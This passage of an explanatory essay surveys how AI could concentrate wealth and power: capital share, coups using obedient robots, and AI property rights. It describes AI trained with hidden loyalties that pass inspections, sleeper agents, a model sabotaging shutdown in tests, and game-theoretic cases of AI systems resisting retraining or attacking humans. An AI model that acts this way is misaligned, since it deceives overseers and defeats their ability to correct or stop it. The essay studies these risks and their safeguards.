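| AI companies also take over a growing share of all production | 95–99% |
| The AI's owners live in the country | no increase |

If the AI's foreign owners take their rent home as goods, ownership doesn't change, but the country becomes poorer because it has less to invest. Its output falls to roughly 70 percent of what it would have been. If the AI's owners live in the country, ownership stays there, but wealth becomes more unequal among its people.

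People in this model still earn about 40 percent of all income, so foreign ownership could rise a long way before full automation. The rent drives the increase. In an earlier version without the rent, foreigners started with 60 percent of the capital and local savers gradually bought them out.

The size of the rent is an assumption. Wossnig notes that the leading AI companies were still losing money when he wrote, and that competition could lower their prices. The 70 percent figure also assumes that the foreign owner can spend the rent only on the country's assets, whereas a real company could invest it anywhere. So the simulation is better evidence that imported AI can transfer ownership abroad than of how much it would transfer. In the model, taxes on the rent limit the foreign share to about 40 or 50 percent.

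Wossnig also tested how differences in returns affect inequality between households. When the typical spread in annual returns rose from 3 to 7 percentage points, the share of wealth owned by the richest 1 percent rose from 12 to 39 percent. This supports Trammell and Patel's view that unequal returns matter a great deal. But inequality in the model eventually stops growing, because workers keep buying shares out of their wages and newcomers with little wealth replace people who die. Full automation would remove those wages, and large inheritances would weaken this effect of deaths.

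### Would capital's share keep rising?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise the capital share substantially but doubts it would reach 100 percent. He asks what would make people keep adding capital forever. Savers want a return of perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year for postponing their spending. They also need to recover their machines' loss in value, which could be 30 percent a year for AI hardware because better models quickly make it obsolete. If savers want 3 percent, each new machine must produce at least 33 percent of its value every year.

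If the return on capital falls so low that saving only replaces old machines, the capital share stops rising, perhaps at 70 or 80 percent. Fast progress therefore pushes the share up by making machines better substitutes for people, but also holds it down by making existing machines lose value sooner.

Binder's estimates suggest that a fully automated economy could meet this condition for some time. Even his cautious case, in which the economy doubles in just over two years, implies a return of about 33 percent a year after ordinary wear. Albrecht's objection is stronger in the long run, when land or energy might become scarce and extra machines would add less. But this scarcity would not necessarily help workers. Trammell and Patel expect nearly all income to go to the owners of natural resources once robot factories and solar panels have filled the available land.

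Albrecht also argues that taxing capital could hurt the people it is supposed to help. Suppose savers insist on 5 percent after tax, and the government takes half of their return. They will then fund new machines only if these earn 10 percent before tax, so the economy has fewer machines, and workers produce and earn less. An agreement between all countries would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but not from saving less. This is a serious problem while most people still live on wages, but it matters much less after full automation, when there would be few wages left to reduce.

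Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, expects paid work to survive because people want to deal with other people. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he points out that the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81 percent in 1810 to about 1 percent two centuries later, while new and better-paid jobs appeared. These include his own trade, podcasting, which did not exist thirty years ago.

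Some experimental evidence supports this preference. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, told Patel about a study in which people paid real money for art prints. They valued a unique print much more if a person had made it than if AI had, but this premium shrank when they learned there were 500 copies. Imas said economists lack the data to predict how far such preferences could support employment.

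In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that even a mild taste for human work could in theory keep the labour share high. He describes a person's satisfaction as

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods the person has and L is the amount of human work. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people only one, but each extra machine-made good soon becomes almost worthless. If L stays at 1 while K rises from 2 to 5 to 10, the share of spending that goes to people rises from 12 to 52 to 99 percent.

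Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero, because things that need no human work could also stay scarce or desirable. Beaches and historical artefacts are limited in number, armies always want to be stronger than their rivals, and inventors will keep creating new products. A concert also takes up an evening that people could spend on something better. Arts, entertainment and recreation account for only 1.1 percent of American output.

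These arguments do not settle how much people would earn, but ownership could become concentrated even if labour's share of income never fell to zero. If that share fell below 5 percent, or if a few star performers earned most of the remaining wages, nearly everyone else's wealth would depend on what they owned or inherited.

### When concentration becomes an existential matter

Thompson first replies to Trammell and Patel that the future they describe sounds wonderful. If AI can do everything, everyone could have food, clothing and any service they want, so it might not matter who owns the robots. This is true only if the owners share, or are made to. Free markets can make goods extremely cheap, but a person with no income still cannot buy them.

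The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that sharing would be essential but thinks it would be easy to afford. In *Dos Capital*, he accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but he doubts those assumptions, especially that humans would remain the owners and that anyone would respect their property claims. If the assumptions held, he would be happy to be a thousand times richer and live without ageing, even if someone else owned a galaxy. He sees the danger as great wealth becoming political power.

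Extreme inequality could become an existential catastrophe if it were permanent and if the owners' wishes decided how nearly all future resources were used.

Several features of an automated economy could make concentrated ownership more permanent. Today, a family that wastes its fortune can work and save again. Without wages, its descendants might never recover, so owners would have a strong reason to stop their heirs from spending too much. Trusts already allow this to some extent, and AI trustees might follow instructions more reliably than human ones. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year, but with returns of 30 percent they would still grow by about a quarter each year. If people could live indefinitely, some fortunes might never pass to an heir.

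The law can also undo such arrangements. For centuries, a rule called the fee tail kept land within a family by preventing heirs from selling it, but most Western countries abolished it one or two centuries ago. Trammell and Patel think redistribution would become easier after automation if democracy survived, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. Inherited wealth is therefore unlikely to be permanent unless the owners also control the government or are beyond its reach.

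The second condition concerns what the owners want. In the interview with Patel, Trammell said that people who never feel they have enough capital will save the most and so end up with most of the wealth. Spending across the economy would then follow their tastes. In the example of the two savers, the one who spent half her return would own about one part in 20,000 of their combined wealth after a century.

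The biggest savers might use their wealth well, perhaps to cure diseases or explore space. But few other people would have the resources to try anything else, so a bad choice could be impossible to correct. The danger would be smaller with thousands of large owners who had different aims than with just one. Trammell and Patel give no probability for either outcome.

Everyone else's ability to object would depend on what power they had left. Trammell and Patel suggest that people who are no longer needed for production could keep some influence because they could still cause damage. In a comment on the essay, Jan Kulveit replied that many of these threats, such as engineered diseases, would do more harm to people than to a government run by machines. A government that took the threats seriously would also have a reason to want fewer people, or to watch them more closely.

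## How a few owners could seize power and keep it

Even the richest owner cannot rule a country alone, because other people have to arrest opponents, collect taxes and keep the power stations running, and any of them can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how automation could remove the need for these people. A small group, or even one person, could then overthrow a government, including in an established democracy.

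### Why rulers have needed other people

Soldiers or other members of the elite carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions because the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening, often by making their success look inevitable. Coups have been rare in established democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so an officer who wants to surround parliament cannot be sure that anyone will follow him.

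Civilians can also resist. An official can leak an illegal order, an electoral commission can refuse to change a result, and strikers can close the ports. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) suggests that industrialisation strengthened this resistance, because literate people living in cities could more easily organise strikes when the state denied them political representation.

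A ruler would not have to persuade robots that did the work of soldiers, or software that did the work of officials. If a few battalions of robots could hold the capital, he would not need to automate the whole army. This is still a future danger. Perlo and colleagues noted in 2025 that armies were not yet widely using fully autonomous robots in combat. But Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that AI is starting to play an important role on the battlefield.

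A head of state could also remove the checks on his power gradually, without robot soldiers. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could have every opponent's tax return audited and leave his allies alone.

### Systems loyal to a leader

Suppose a government replaces some of its soldiers with robots during a confrontation with a rival state. The president argues that the robots must reliably obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but never decide which takes priority when the two conflict. If he later orders the robots to close parliament, they might obey.

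The plotter in this case needs formal authority, enough robots to overcome any resistance, and a command system that puts his orders above the law. He may not have been planning a coup when he asked for such a system, since leaders have everyday reasons to want obedient staff. A crisis makes his task easier because officials become more willing to skip tests.

Forethought recommends dividing control of the robots. Different groups of robots could answer to different officers, or a large group could act only after several people approved the order, with a court able to veto it. Governments could also forbid autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens and leave human soldiers to deal with any domestic revolt. As a last resort, each robot could have a remote off-switch that works independently of its AI.

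Making robots obey the law is harder than it sounds. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the supreme court may both claim to have the law on their side. If the robots always accepted the court's interpretation, the judges could stage a coup themselves. Human soldiers would probably ignore a court that gave itself all the powers of government, but it is difficult to write a rule for when a robot should do the same.

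### Hidden loyalties

An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it appears to serve its official users but works for someone else. An executive at a leading AI company would be best placed to build such a system. He could replace his researchers with AI systems that obey him, and tell those systems to train a successor that is secretly loyal to him. The successor would build the same loyalty into the systems it trained, and eventually the army would buy robots designed by one of them. The robots would pass every inspection and behave normally until the executive told them to act.

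To seize power using AI systems that are secretly loyal to him, an owner needs control over their training, no honest colleague who could notice the hidden loyalty, and a customer, such as the army, that uses the systems widely. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide a goal until they can act on it. In 2025, however, Forethought considered this kind of deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to add a hidden loyalty to a prominent AI system without anyone noticing.

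Companies could make it harder to give an AI model a hidden loyalty by having separate teams control different stages of development and several people review all the code. Auditors could search for hidden goals if they could examine the training data and the inside of the model as well as its answers. A company could also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. The fingerprint would reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty already present when training ended.

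The army could protect itself by buying robots from several suppliers, so that no single supplier could turn enough of them against the government. But if all the suppliers used the same company's AI to design their robots, a hidden loyalty in that AI could spread to every robot in the army.

### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

Someone with much better AI than everyone else could attack a government from outside. They could use it to find flaws in the software of the army's robots, then disable some of the robots and take control of the rest. They could also design new weapons in secret, or break into a system that advises military officers and use it to tell all the officers at once that the coup had already succeeded.

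Someone plotting to seize power needs a large lead in AI that others cannot quickly close and preferably do not know about. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, and they may never release the most dangerous abilities to the public. A delay of a few months before release would matter much more if AI systems were doing the research and improving rapidly. The company would also need fewer human researchers, so the best model might be available only to a few executives or officials.

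This plotter is easier to stop if other people have equally good AI. A company could give its board, its auditors and legislators from several parties the same strategic advice its chief executive gets. It could give its best hacking tools first to the people who protect government and military computers, so that they could fix the flaws the tools find. Laws could require companies to disclose what their internal models can do and to keep records of how executives use them.

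A determined leader could remove some of these protections. Forethought still expects them to help, because many people who would seize power if it were easy would not spend years making it possible. It calls the overall risk alarmingly high, but its evidence is invented scenarios and past coups by human soldiers. The danger would be much greater with one dominant AI project than with several, since similarly capable projects could check one another's systems.

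### How factories become military power

A plotter could also build a private army. Doing this in secret is almost impossible today because it takes many people a long time, and some of them would talk. If robots did all the work, no one else would have to know. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI company builds a huge number of factories and general-purpose robots for ordinary business. When the government tries to break the company up, the chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones, which he uses against military and government leaders.

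The robots in an automated pump factory could assemble drones if given new instructions and the right parts. Forethought therefore thinks governments should supervise factories according to what they could produce, not just what they produce now. Inspectors could also watch for purchases of explosives, though a plotter might not need them. Perlo and colleagues also describe research in which people bypassed the safety rules of some commercial robots. An attacker who did this could make the robots detonate explosives or run into people.

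Countries, too, can turn civilian technology into military strength. OpenAI cites the marine chronometer, a clock that let merchant ships work out their longitude. Navies also used it, and European fleets could then reach countries that had been out of their reach. In OpenAI's view, general-purpose technology and economic strength have often affected the balance of power more than any particular weapon.

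If industry can reproduce itself, a small difference in growth rate can soon become a large difference in strength. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) note in *The Industrial Explosion* that the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, far longer than the year or so estimated for self-reproducing industry. The table shows two rival countries that start with the same amount of industry, which doubles every year in country A and every two years in country B.

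| Years | Country A | Country B | A's industry compared with B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | the same |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 2 times |
| 4 | 1,600 | 400 | 4 times |
| 6 | 6,400 | 800 | 8 times |
| 10 | 102,400 | 3,200 | 32 times |

After ten years, A could match B's entire output using about 3 percent of its own industry. If B had started with three times as much industry as A, A would still have caught up in just over three years. But if B learned after four years to double its industry every year, A's lead would stay at four to one. Even a much larger lead might not be enough to conquer a country with nuclear weapons.

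The gap could grow faster still if larger economies also grew at a higher rate. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become cheaper as factories gain experience, so that the growth rate itself doubles after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) represents this kind of growth with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

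where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years and k determines how strongly size increases growth. Suppose one country starts with 60 units of output and another with 40, and k is 0.001. They initially grow at 6 and 4 percent a year. The larger country's share of their combined output rises from 60 percent to 69 percent after 10 years, 86 percent after 15 years and 98 percent after 16 and a half years. Soon after that, the formula gives the larger country infinite output, so it can describe only part of the process.

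### Rivals and supply chains

That calculation leaves out trade and copying. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all the other countries traded with one another, they would form a larger economy and grow faster. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that level, because its share would rise to about 70 percent if it grew as Britain's did during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

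Supply chains also cross borders, and no country can make advanced chips alone without a large loss of output, at least for a while. Forethought doubts that this would stop a leading country, which could accept slower growth for a short time or reduce its imports gradually. It would be a bigger problem for a single company, which needs its suppliers' cooperation while it builds up its industry. But supply chains provide less protection against a quick coup than against a long dictatorship, because a plotter might need only enough drones to seize the capital and could already have stockpiled the parts.

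A stronger objection is that rivals can copy the leader. They can study its products, hire its engineers or steal its designs, all of which are cheaper than inventing something new. Much of the new industry might also be outside the leading country. An American AI company, for example, could earn money by showing German workers how to make robots in their existing factories, and Germany would then have the robots.

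To keep its lead, a government would have to stop its own companies from making many profitable sales. Current American policy partly favours such sales. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes American dominance in AI as the goal and technology exports as one means to it, but these exports also help other countries. Forethought concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a determined effort to prevent copying. The leaders of a successful coup might be able to organise such an effort, because they could use obedient AI systems to control the whole economy.

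In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) modelled competition between a leader and a follower that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations because the true values are so uncertain. In some, the follower caught up by copying. In others, even a modest lead became overwhelming, sometimes without any AI that could improve itself, because the leader reinvested its profits and learned from using its systems.

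A follower in the model gains much more by acting while the gap is still small. It can delay or prevent a lead that comes from reinvestment, but it usually can't do either when the lead comes from self-improving AI and self-improvement has already begun. The model probably makes a decisive lead look easier to achieve than it would be, because it assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and always works reliably.

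Authoritarian states might have an advantage in this competition. In a Forethought podcast, Davidson and Will MacAskill discussed whether such states could achieve industrial dominance even if they lost the race to develop artificial general intelligence.

Rival owners within a country also have reasons to stop any one of them from taking over. Trammell and Ho point out that rich people already police one another in a sense, because their taxes pay for a legal system that catches tax cheats. This is some protection against one owner acting alone, but the owners could agree to share power and exclude everyone else.

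### Molecular manufacturing

Long before modern AI, people worried that factories made of tiny machines could rapidly arm a small group. This kind of production was called molecular manufacturing, and later atomically precise manufacturing. The engineer Eric Drexler analysed how it might work in *Nanosystems* (1992). Small machines can work faster than large ones, so a factory made of them might copy itself very quickly.

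In a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder feared that such factories would make powerful weapons cheap and plentiful, and that this could start an unstable arms race. Weapons that a rival country could produce in large numbers at short notice would be much harder to count than missile silos.

Nobody has built a factory of this kind, but the idea is still proposed as the last phase of the industrial explosion. Davidson and Hadshar use examples from biology to suggest that very fast reproduction is possible. Some bacteria can double in hours, and fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days under ideal conditions. However, a fruit fly only makes more fruit flies, while an industrial system would also have to make everything else a modern economy uses. Ordinary robot factories raise much the same fear about weapons and depend on less speculative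 technology.

### How a dictatorship could become permanent

Dictatorships have ended because the dictator died, his allies turned on him, his people revolted or another country defeated him. A dictatorship would have to survive all of these threats to be permanent.

AI could help a ruler keep power after a coup by reducing the threats from allies and revolts. He could replace even his closest supporters with AI systems that obey him, so nobody in the palace could betray him. Strikes would not hurt him if machines did the work, and automated surveillance could identify opponents before they organised.

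The ruler's death would be a harder problem. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI systems could keep pursuing the same goals for an extremely long time. Human successors have their own opinions, but computers can copy digital information without errors and compare each copy with the original. A ruler could therefore leave instructions for AI systems to enforce after he died.

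After a coup, other countries would be the remaining threat to the new ruler. If the coup happened in the country with the most advanced AI, the ruler might eventually control the rest of the world. He could also claim resources in space, including solar energy, less than a billionth of which reaches Earth. Forethought thinks taking these resources could make an existing lead permanent, even if it could not create one.

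In *The Totalitarian Threat*, another chapter of the 2008 book, the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate fell to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and rose to 25 percent if only one country remained. These are personal guesses from before modern AI, but the large difference between them shows how much he thought rival states would help prevent such a dictatorship.

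Instructions preserved by digital copying can still be unclear. Over centuries, AI systems would face situations the ruler never imagined, just as military robots might face a constitutional crisis their developers did not foresee. Two systems with identical instructions could interpret them differently and come into conflict. AI could therefore plausibly make a dictatorship last much longer than any in history, but it is much less certain that it could make one last forever.

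### The dangers of sharing the technology

Giving everyone access to the same technology might guard against concentrated power, but if everyone owned automated weapons factories, criminals and terrorists would own them too. Trammell and Ho compare the case for wide access with the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership would protect people from an oppressive state.

Forethought therefore recommends different rules for different abilities. The public could usually have access to AI that gives strategic advice. The best hacking tools should go first to the people who protect important computer systems. Weapons design should remain restricted, but several parts of the government should supervise it so that no one person controls it. Forethought thinks the risk of a coup is highest when only one person or group has access to an ability. A total ban on a dangerous ability would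 be safer only if nobody could get around it, because a person who alone evaded the ban would have no rivals.

A single national AI project involves the same trade-off. It could reduce dangerous competition and better protect its models from foreign spies. But the whole army might depend on its systems, and perhaps nobody outside the project would have the skill to check them for hidden loyalties. Forethought would avoid a single project unless it were necessary to reduce other risks.

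### How experts rate the danger

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares the risks from AI using a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

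The survey covered 24 risks. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies would take no new measures, and once assuming practical, affordable ones. These are the five risks that they rated most severe without new measures:

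| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | Chance of catastrophe with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

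The differences among the top risks are too small to rank them. The 95 percent confidence interval for concentration of power runs from 12.1 to 24.8 percent, which includes the estimates for the other four risks. Of all the experts, 23.5 percent put concentration of power among the three risks that worried them most, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent.

The 18 percent includes outcomes less severe than a permanent dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues defined concentration of power broadly enough to include an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. They counted an outcome as a catastrophe if it caused a financial loss of more than $100 billion, more than a million deaths, or harm to society on the scale of a worldwide collapse of democracy. A loss of $100 billion would be serious, but the world could recover from it.

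The experts may also have been more worried than most of their colleagues, because some volunteered for the study and all rated only risks they knew about. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The survey is good evidence that many people who study AI risks take concentration of power as seriously as weapons and cyberattacks, but weak evidence about self-reproducing factories or robot armies, which may not exist by 2030.

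## What happens to property when AI systems can own it

An AI system cannot legally own anything today. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains that the company that made the system owns both it and any money it earns. For example, the model that ran the shop in Anthropic's office chose the stock and set the prices, but did not own the takings. If the law changed, AI systems could own factories and data centres, and they might one day find it more profitable to ignore people's property claims than to respect them.

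### How software can control property without being a person

A company is already a legal person, so it can own land, sign contracts and go to court, whoever or whatever makes its decisions. Software that controls a company therefore controls its property, even though the software has no legal standing of its own.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites two law professors who have explored how software could control companies. Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that existing business law already allows software to run a company by itself. In his method, a founder registers a limited liability company, writes into its governing agreement that it will do whatever a certain program decides, and then gives up her own membership. The company then has no members, so nobody owns it, but it keeps its bank account and contracts, and the program keeps making decisions. In *Algorithmic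 Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki argued that software can operate through legal entities like this, and that the ease of setting up new ones changes who is held responsible for any harm.

Delaware requires corporate directors to be human, so an AI system could not legally sit on the board of a corporation registered there. The rules for limited liability companies are looser. In Delaware and Wyoming, their founding documents do not have to name the owners, so a customer might not be able to tell from those documents whether a company has any.

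Wyoming and Tennessee have passed laws that give legal status as entities to decentralised autonomous organisations, the software-run firms in Critch's faster story. Arbel and colleagues think the two states have already accepted the main principle, that secure software can replace human managers. This route has therefore gone further than Bayern's, which depends on his reading of the statutes.

A digital wallet gives a program control of money without any such law. A digital currency network checks only whether a payment was signed with the right secret key, so a program that holds the key can spend the money. It could buy computing power from any willing seller, but it could not register land in its own name or sue a supplier who took its money and delivered nothing.

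Some American lawmakers want to bar AI systems from owning any property. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) cites an analysis of state legislation that denies AI legal personhood. Such a law would stop an AI system from owning a factory in its own name, but not from running a company that owned the factory, unless the law also covered companies.

### The A-corp proposal

Arbel and colleagues want governments to allow companies run by AI but to make them easy to identify. To show why this matters, they imagine a household that asks an AI assistant to speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults AI systems from several other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one approved using that network.

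One proposal is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. AI systems would run it, but identifiable people would have to own it. Any change of owner would take effect only once it was publicly recorded.

If the pump company were an A-corp, its owners would give a secret digital key to an AI manager. The manager could then issue narrower permissions to other programs. One program might be allowed only to inspect the stock, and another to order up to $10,000 of steel. Every order would carry a digital signature that the steel supplier could check against a national register in a fraction of a second. If an order were illegal, investigators could trace the signature to the permission behind it, and from there to the A-corp and its owners. The law would treat the program's signed actions as the company's own, so the company could not blame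 a rogue program.

Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to influence how AI systems behave. An AI system needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. If a court can take these away from the A-corp, the system running it has a reason to obey the law and to share the key only with programs that have the same goals. A-corps that share it carelessly will lose their money and disappear. This reasoning assumes only that AI systems act in ways that tend to achieve their goals, not that they feel fear or greed.

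The same need for resources could limit an AI system that copied itself to a hidden server. Arbel and colleagues compare the copy to DNA in a test tube, which does nothing by itself. The copy would need computing power to run, and Arbel and colleagues would require sellers of computing power to check that every AI customer belonged to a registered A-corp. They accept that some sellers would rather not know, and suggest making those sellers jointly liable for any harm. But a system that could break into other people's computers could get computing power without buying it.

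One objection is that an AI system might behave well only until its A-corp was rich enough to defy the law. Arbel and colleagues reply that the authorities could watch an A-corp's wealth grow and confiscate it, whereas a system without a legal way to earn money would gather resources out of sight. They also expect other A-corps to help stop one that defied the law, because an orderly economy would be profitable for them. But confiscation works only while the authorities are stronger than the company, so the threat of it gives an A-corp that runs the power stations a much weaker reason to obey the law than it gives one that owns a single warehouse.

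The human owners of an A-corp would still legally own it, but AI systems would have nearly all the practical control. Owners who disliked the results could still pay the company's money out to themselves and close it. Arbel and colleagues suggest that some owners would instead let a successful AI manager spend part of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary. AI systems could then become consumers without legally owning anything.

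A-corps could also speed up gradual disempowerment by moving more of the economy under AI control. Arbel and colleagues answer that without A-corps, the profits from automation might go to a few AI companies, and that voters could tax A-corps, limit their size or keep them out of critical industries. This would work only if voters still had the power to do these things, which people who worry about disempowerment doubt. The register could at least show voters how many companies AI systems were running and who owned those companies.

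### Why people and AI systems might fight

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for harm in their own right. They aim to protect people, so their argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious or can suffer.

They are concerned with AI systems that have different goals from ours, can predict how people will react, and have moderate power. Such systems would have some chance of escaping human control, but could not be sure of winning a fight. In their view, today's systems are weaker than this because people can still reliably control them.

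Suppose a company owns an AI system that shares 40 percent of the company's goals, and could replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The company has a strong commercial reason to switch the old system off or retrain it, and the law would support the company. The system has an equally strong reason to resist, because it cannot achieve its goals once it is off. If it fights back, it could harm anyone who might help the company, including people who had no part in the decision.

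Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a two-player game between humans and AI systems. Attacking means permanently disempowering the other side, which for humans includes shutting the systems down or retraining them. The numbers show how much each side gets of whatever it values.

| | AI systems attack | AI systems keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | Humans 1,000, AI 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
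| Humans keep the peace | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | Humans 3,000, AI 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between the two pump companies that dropped their board meetings. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000.

Only the order of the numbers matters. That order follows from assuming that a winner can take the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, and that striking first is better than defending. Salib and Goldstein accept that other assumptions would produce a different game. If defence were easier than attack, for example, peace might depend much less on the law.

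Some evidence suggests that AI systems resist being switched off. In a 2025 test that Arbel and colleagues describe, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 trials. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of the model itself. The result makes the assumption that AI systems would resist shutdown more plausible, but behaviour that changes so much with a few words is weak evidence about whether a future system would attack a whole society.

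### How contracts could make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein consider several ways to prevent this conflict. Punishing AI systems for attacking would not work, because a system that already expects people to switch it off has nothing more to lose.

Giving AI systems a right not to be switched off would not be enough either. Such a right benefits the systems only by making people worse off, so the systems would expect people to withdraw it once it became too great a burden. People might also fear the systems' growing strength and attack while they could still win. Historians have used this kind of fear to explain the outbreak of the First World War.

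Trade is different because both sides can gain. Suppose a seller has goods worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, and they agree on a price of 3. If both keep their word, the seller gains 2 and the buyer gains 3. Without a court, the buyer could take the goods and refuse to pay, or the seller could take the money and deliver nothing. Each expects to be cheated, so they do not trade. A court that makes cheats pay compensation removes the reason to cheat, so the sale goes ahead.

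A contract between people and AI systems never to attack each other would be unenforceable, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to sue for breach. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on a very large number of small contracts. For instance, people might provide computing power in exchange for a cure for cancer. An attack would end this trade, so each side would have to weigh what it could seize now against what it could earn from future trade.

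A simple extension of their game shows how much trade would be needed. Suppose that future trade is worth an extra amount V to each side, and that they receive it only if both keep the peace. With V at 3,000, the payoffs are:

| | AI systems attack | AI systems keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | Humans 1,000, AI 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans keep the peace | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | Humans 6,000, AI 6,000 |

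If each side expects the other to keep the peace, it now does better by keeping it too, because 6,000 is more than 5,000. This holds whenever V is above 2,000. Trade reaches that level more easily when the two sides care more about the future. A gain of 150 a year is worth 3,000 today to a side that discounts future gains at 5 percent a year (150 / 0.05), but only 1,500 at 10 percent.

However, if either side expects an attack, it still does better by attacking. Peace is the better choice only if the chance that the other side will be peaceful is greater than

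1,000 / (V − 1,000)

Each side has to believe that this chance is above about 67 percent when V is 2,500, above 50 percent when V is 3,000, and above 10 percent when V is 11,000. Salib and Goldstein expect contract rights to make cooperation the best strategy whatever the other side does. But in this simplified version, rights make peace possible, not certain, and a false alarm could still start a war. Legal rights might also help by giving both sides a public reason to expect peace.

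### When AI systems no longer gain from trade

The argument depends on people having something to sell. Suppose trade is still worth 3,000 to people but only 500 to the AI systems, because the systems can make nearly everything they want more cheaply themselves. Peace gives the systems 3,500, while an attack on peaceful humans gives them 5,000. The systems would attack, and people who foresaw this would attack as well. Contract rights would no longer prevent the conflict, although they would still exist.

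Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could keep human work useful for longer than many people expect. They compare this to small fish that clean the teeth of larger fish without being eaten. But an AI system could build another robot to do the work, whereas the larger fish cannot clean its own teeth.

In the earlier example of a $30,000 robot, an hour of human packing saved at most 57 cents' worth of robot time. If 3 billion people each worked 2,000 hours a year at that rate, the AI systems would save at most $3.4 trillion a year. That is less than a tenth of what the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced in 2021, and the AI systems would have to pay wages out of those savings. The land and electricity that supported those people might be worth more to the AI systems than the people's work.

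People could also offer land, mines and power stations they owned. This protects them less than offering work does, because an attacker who killed them could still seize their property but would lose their skilled work. Skills that machines could not copy would protect people best, for as long as any such skills remained.

The conflict might begin before trade lost its value. Suppose both sides knew that trade would become worthless to the AI systems in ten years. People would expect an attack in the tenth year, so they would want to strike in the ninth. The AI systems would expect that and want to strike in the eighth. Salib and Goldstein make a similar argument against relying on a right not to be switched off, but it also applies to contracts if both sides know when the gains from trade will end. Uncertainty about the date would help keep the peace, since neither side would know when to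 strike first.

Salib and Goldstein accept that an extremely powerful AI system might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Their proposal is therefore a plausible way to reduce the danger while people and AI systems are roughly matched in power and useful to each other, but it offers little protection after that.

### Would a shared legal system protect people?

People with nothing to trade might still be safe if AI systems needed the legal system to deal with one another. The economist Robin Hanson holds that shared law protects people better than shared values. Most people already live safely among strangers who want different things. A rich pensioner who produces nothing keeps her house because the same courts protect everyone else's, and few people would want to live under courts that could take it from her.

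*Against Coercion* (2026) uses a similar argument to explain why even a superintelligent AI system might keep an agreement with people. Such systems would need protection from each other as well as from humans. The paper's proposal would give each AI system permanent ownership of its own weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and of the computing resources it needs to exist. This conflicts with the A-corp proposal, which depends on courts being able to take away a system's computing power, because that is their strongest means of making it obey.

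The weakness in both arguments is that a legal system can protect some owners and exclude others. European settlers in many colonies respected one another's land titles while taking land from the people who already lived there. AI systems could similarly follow strict property rules among themselves without extending those protections to humans.

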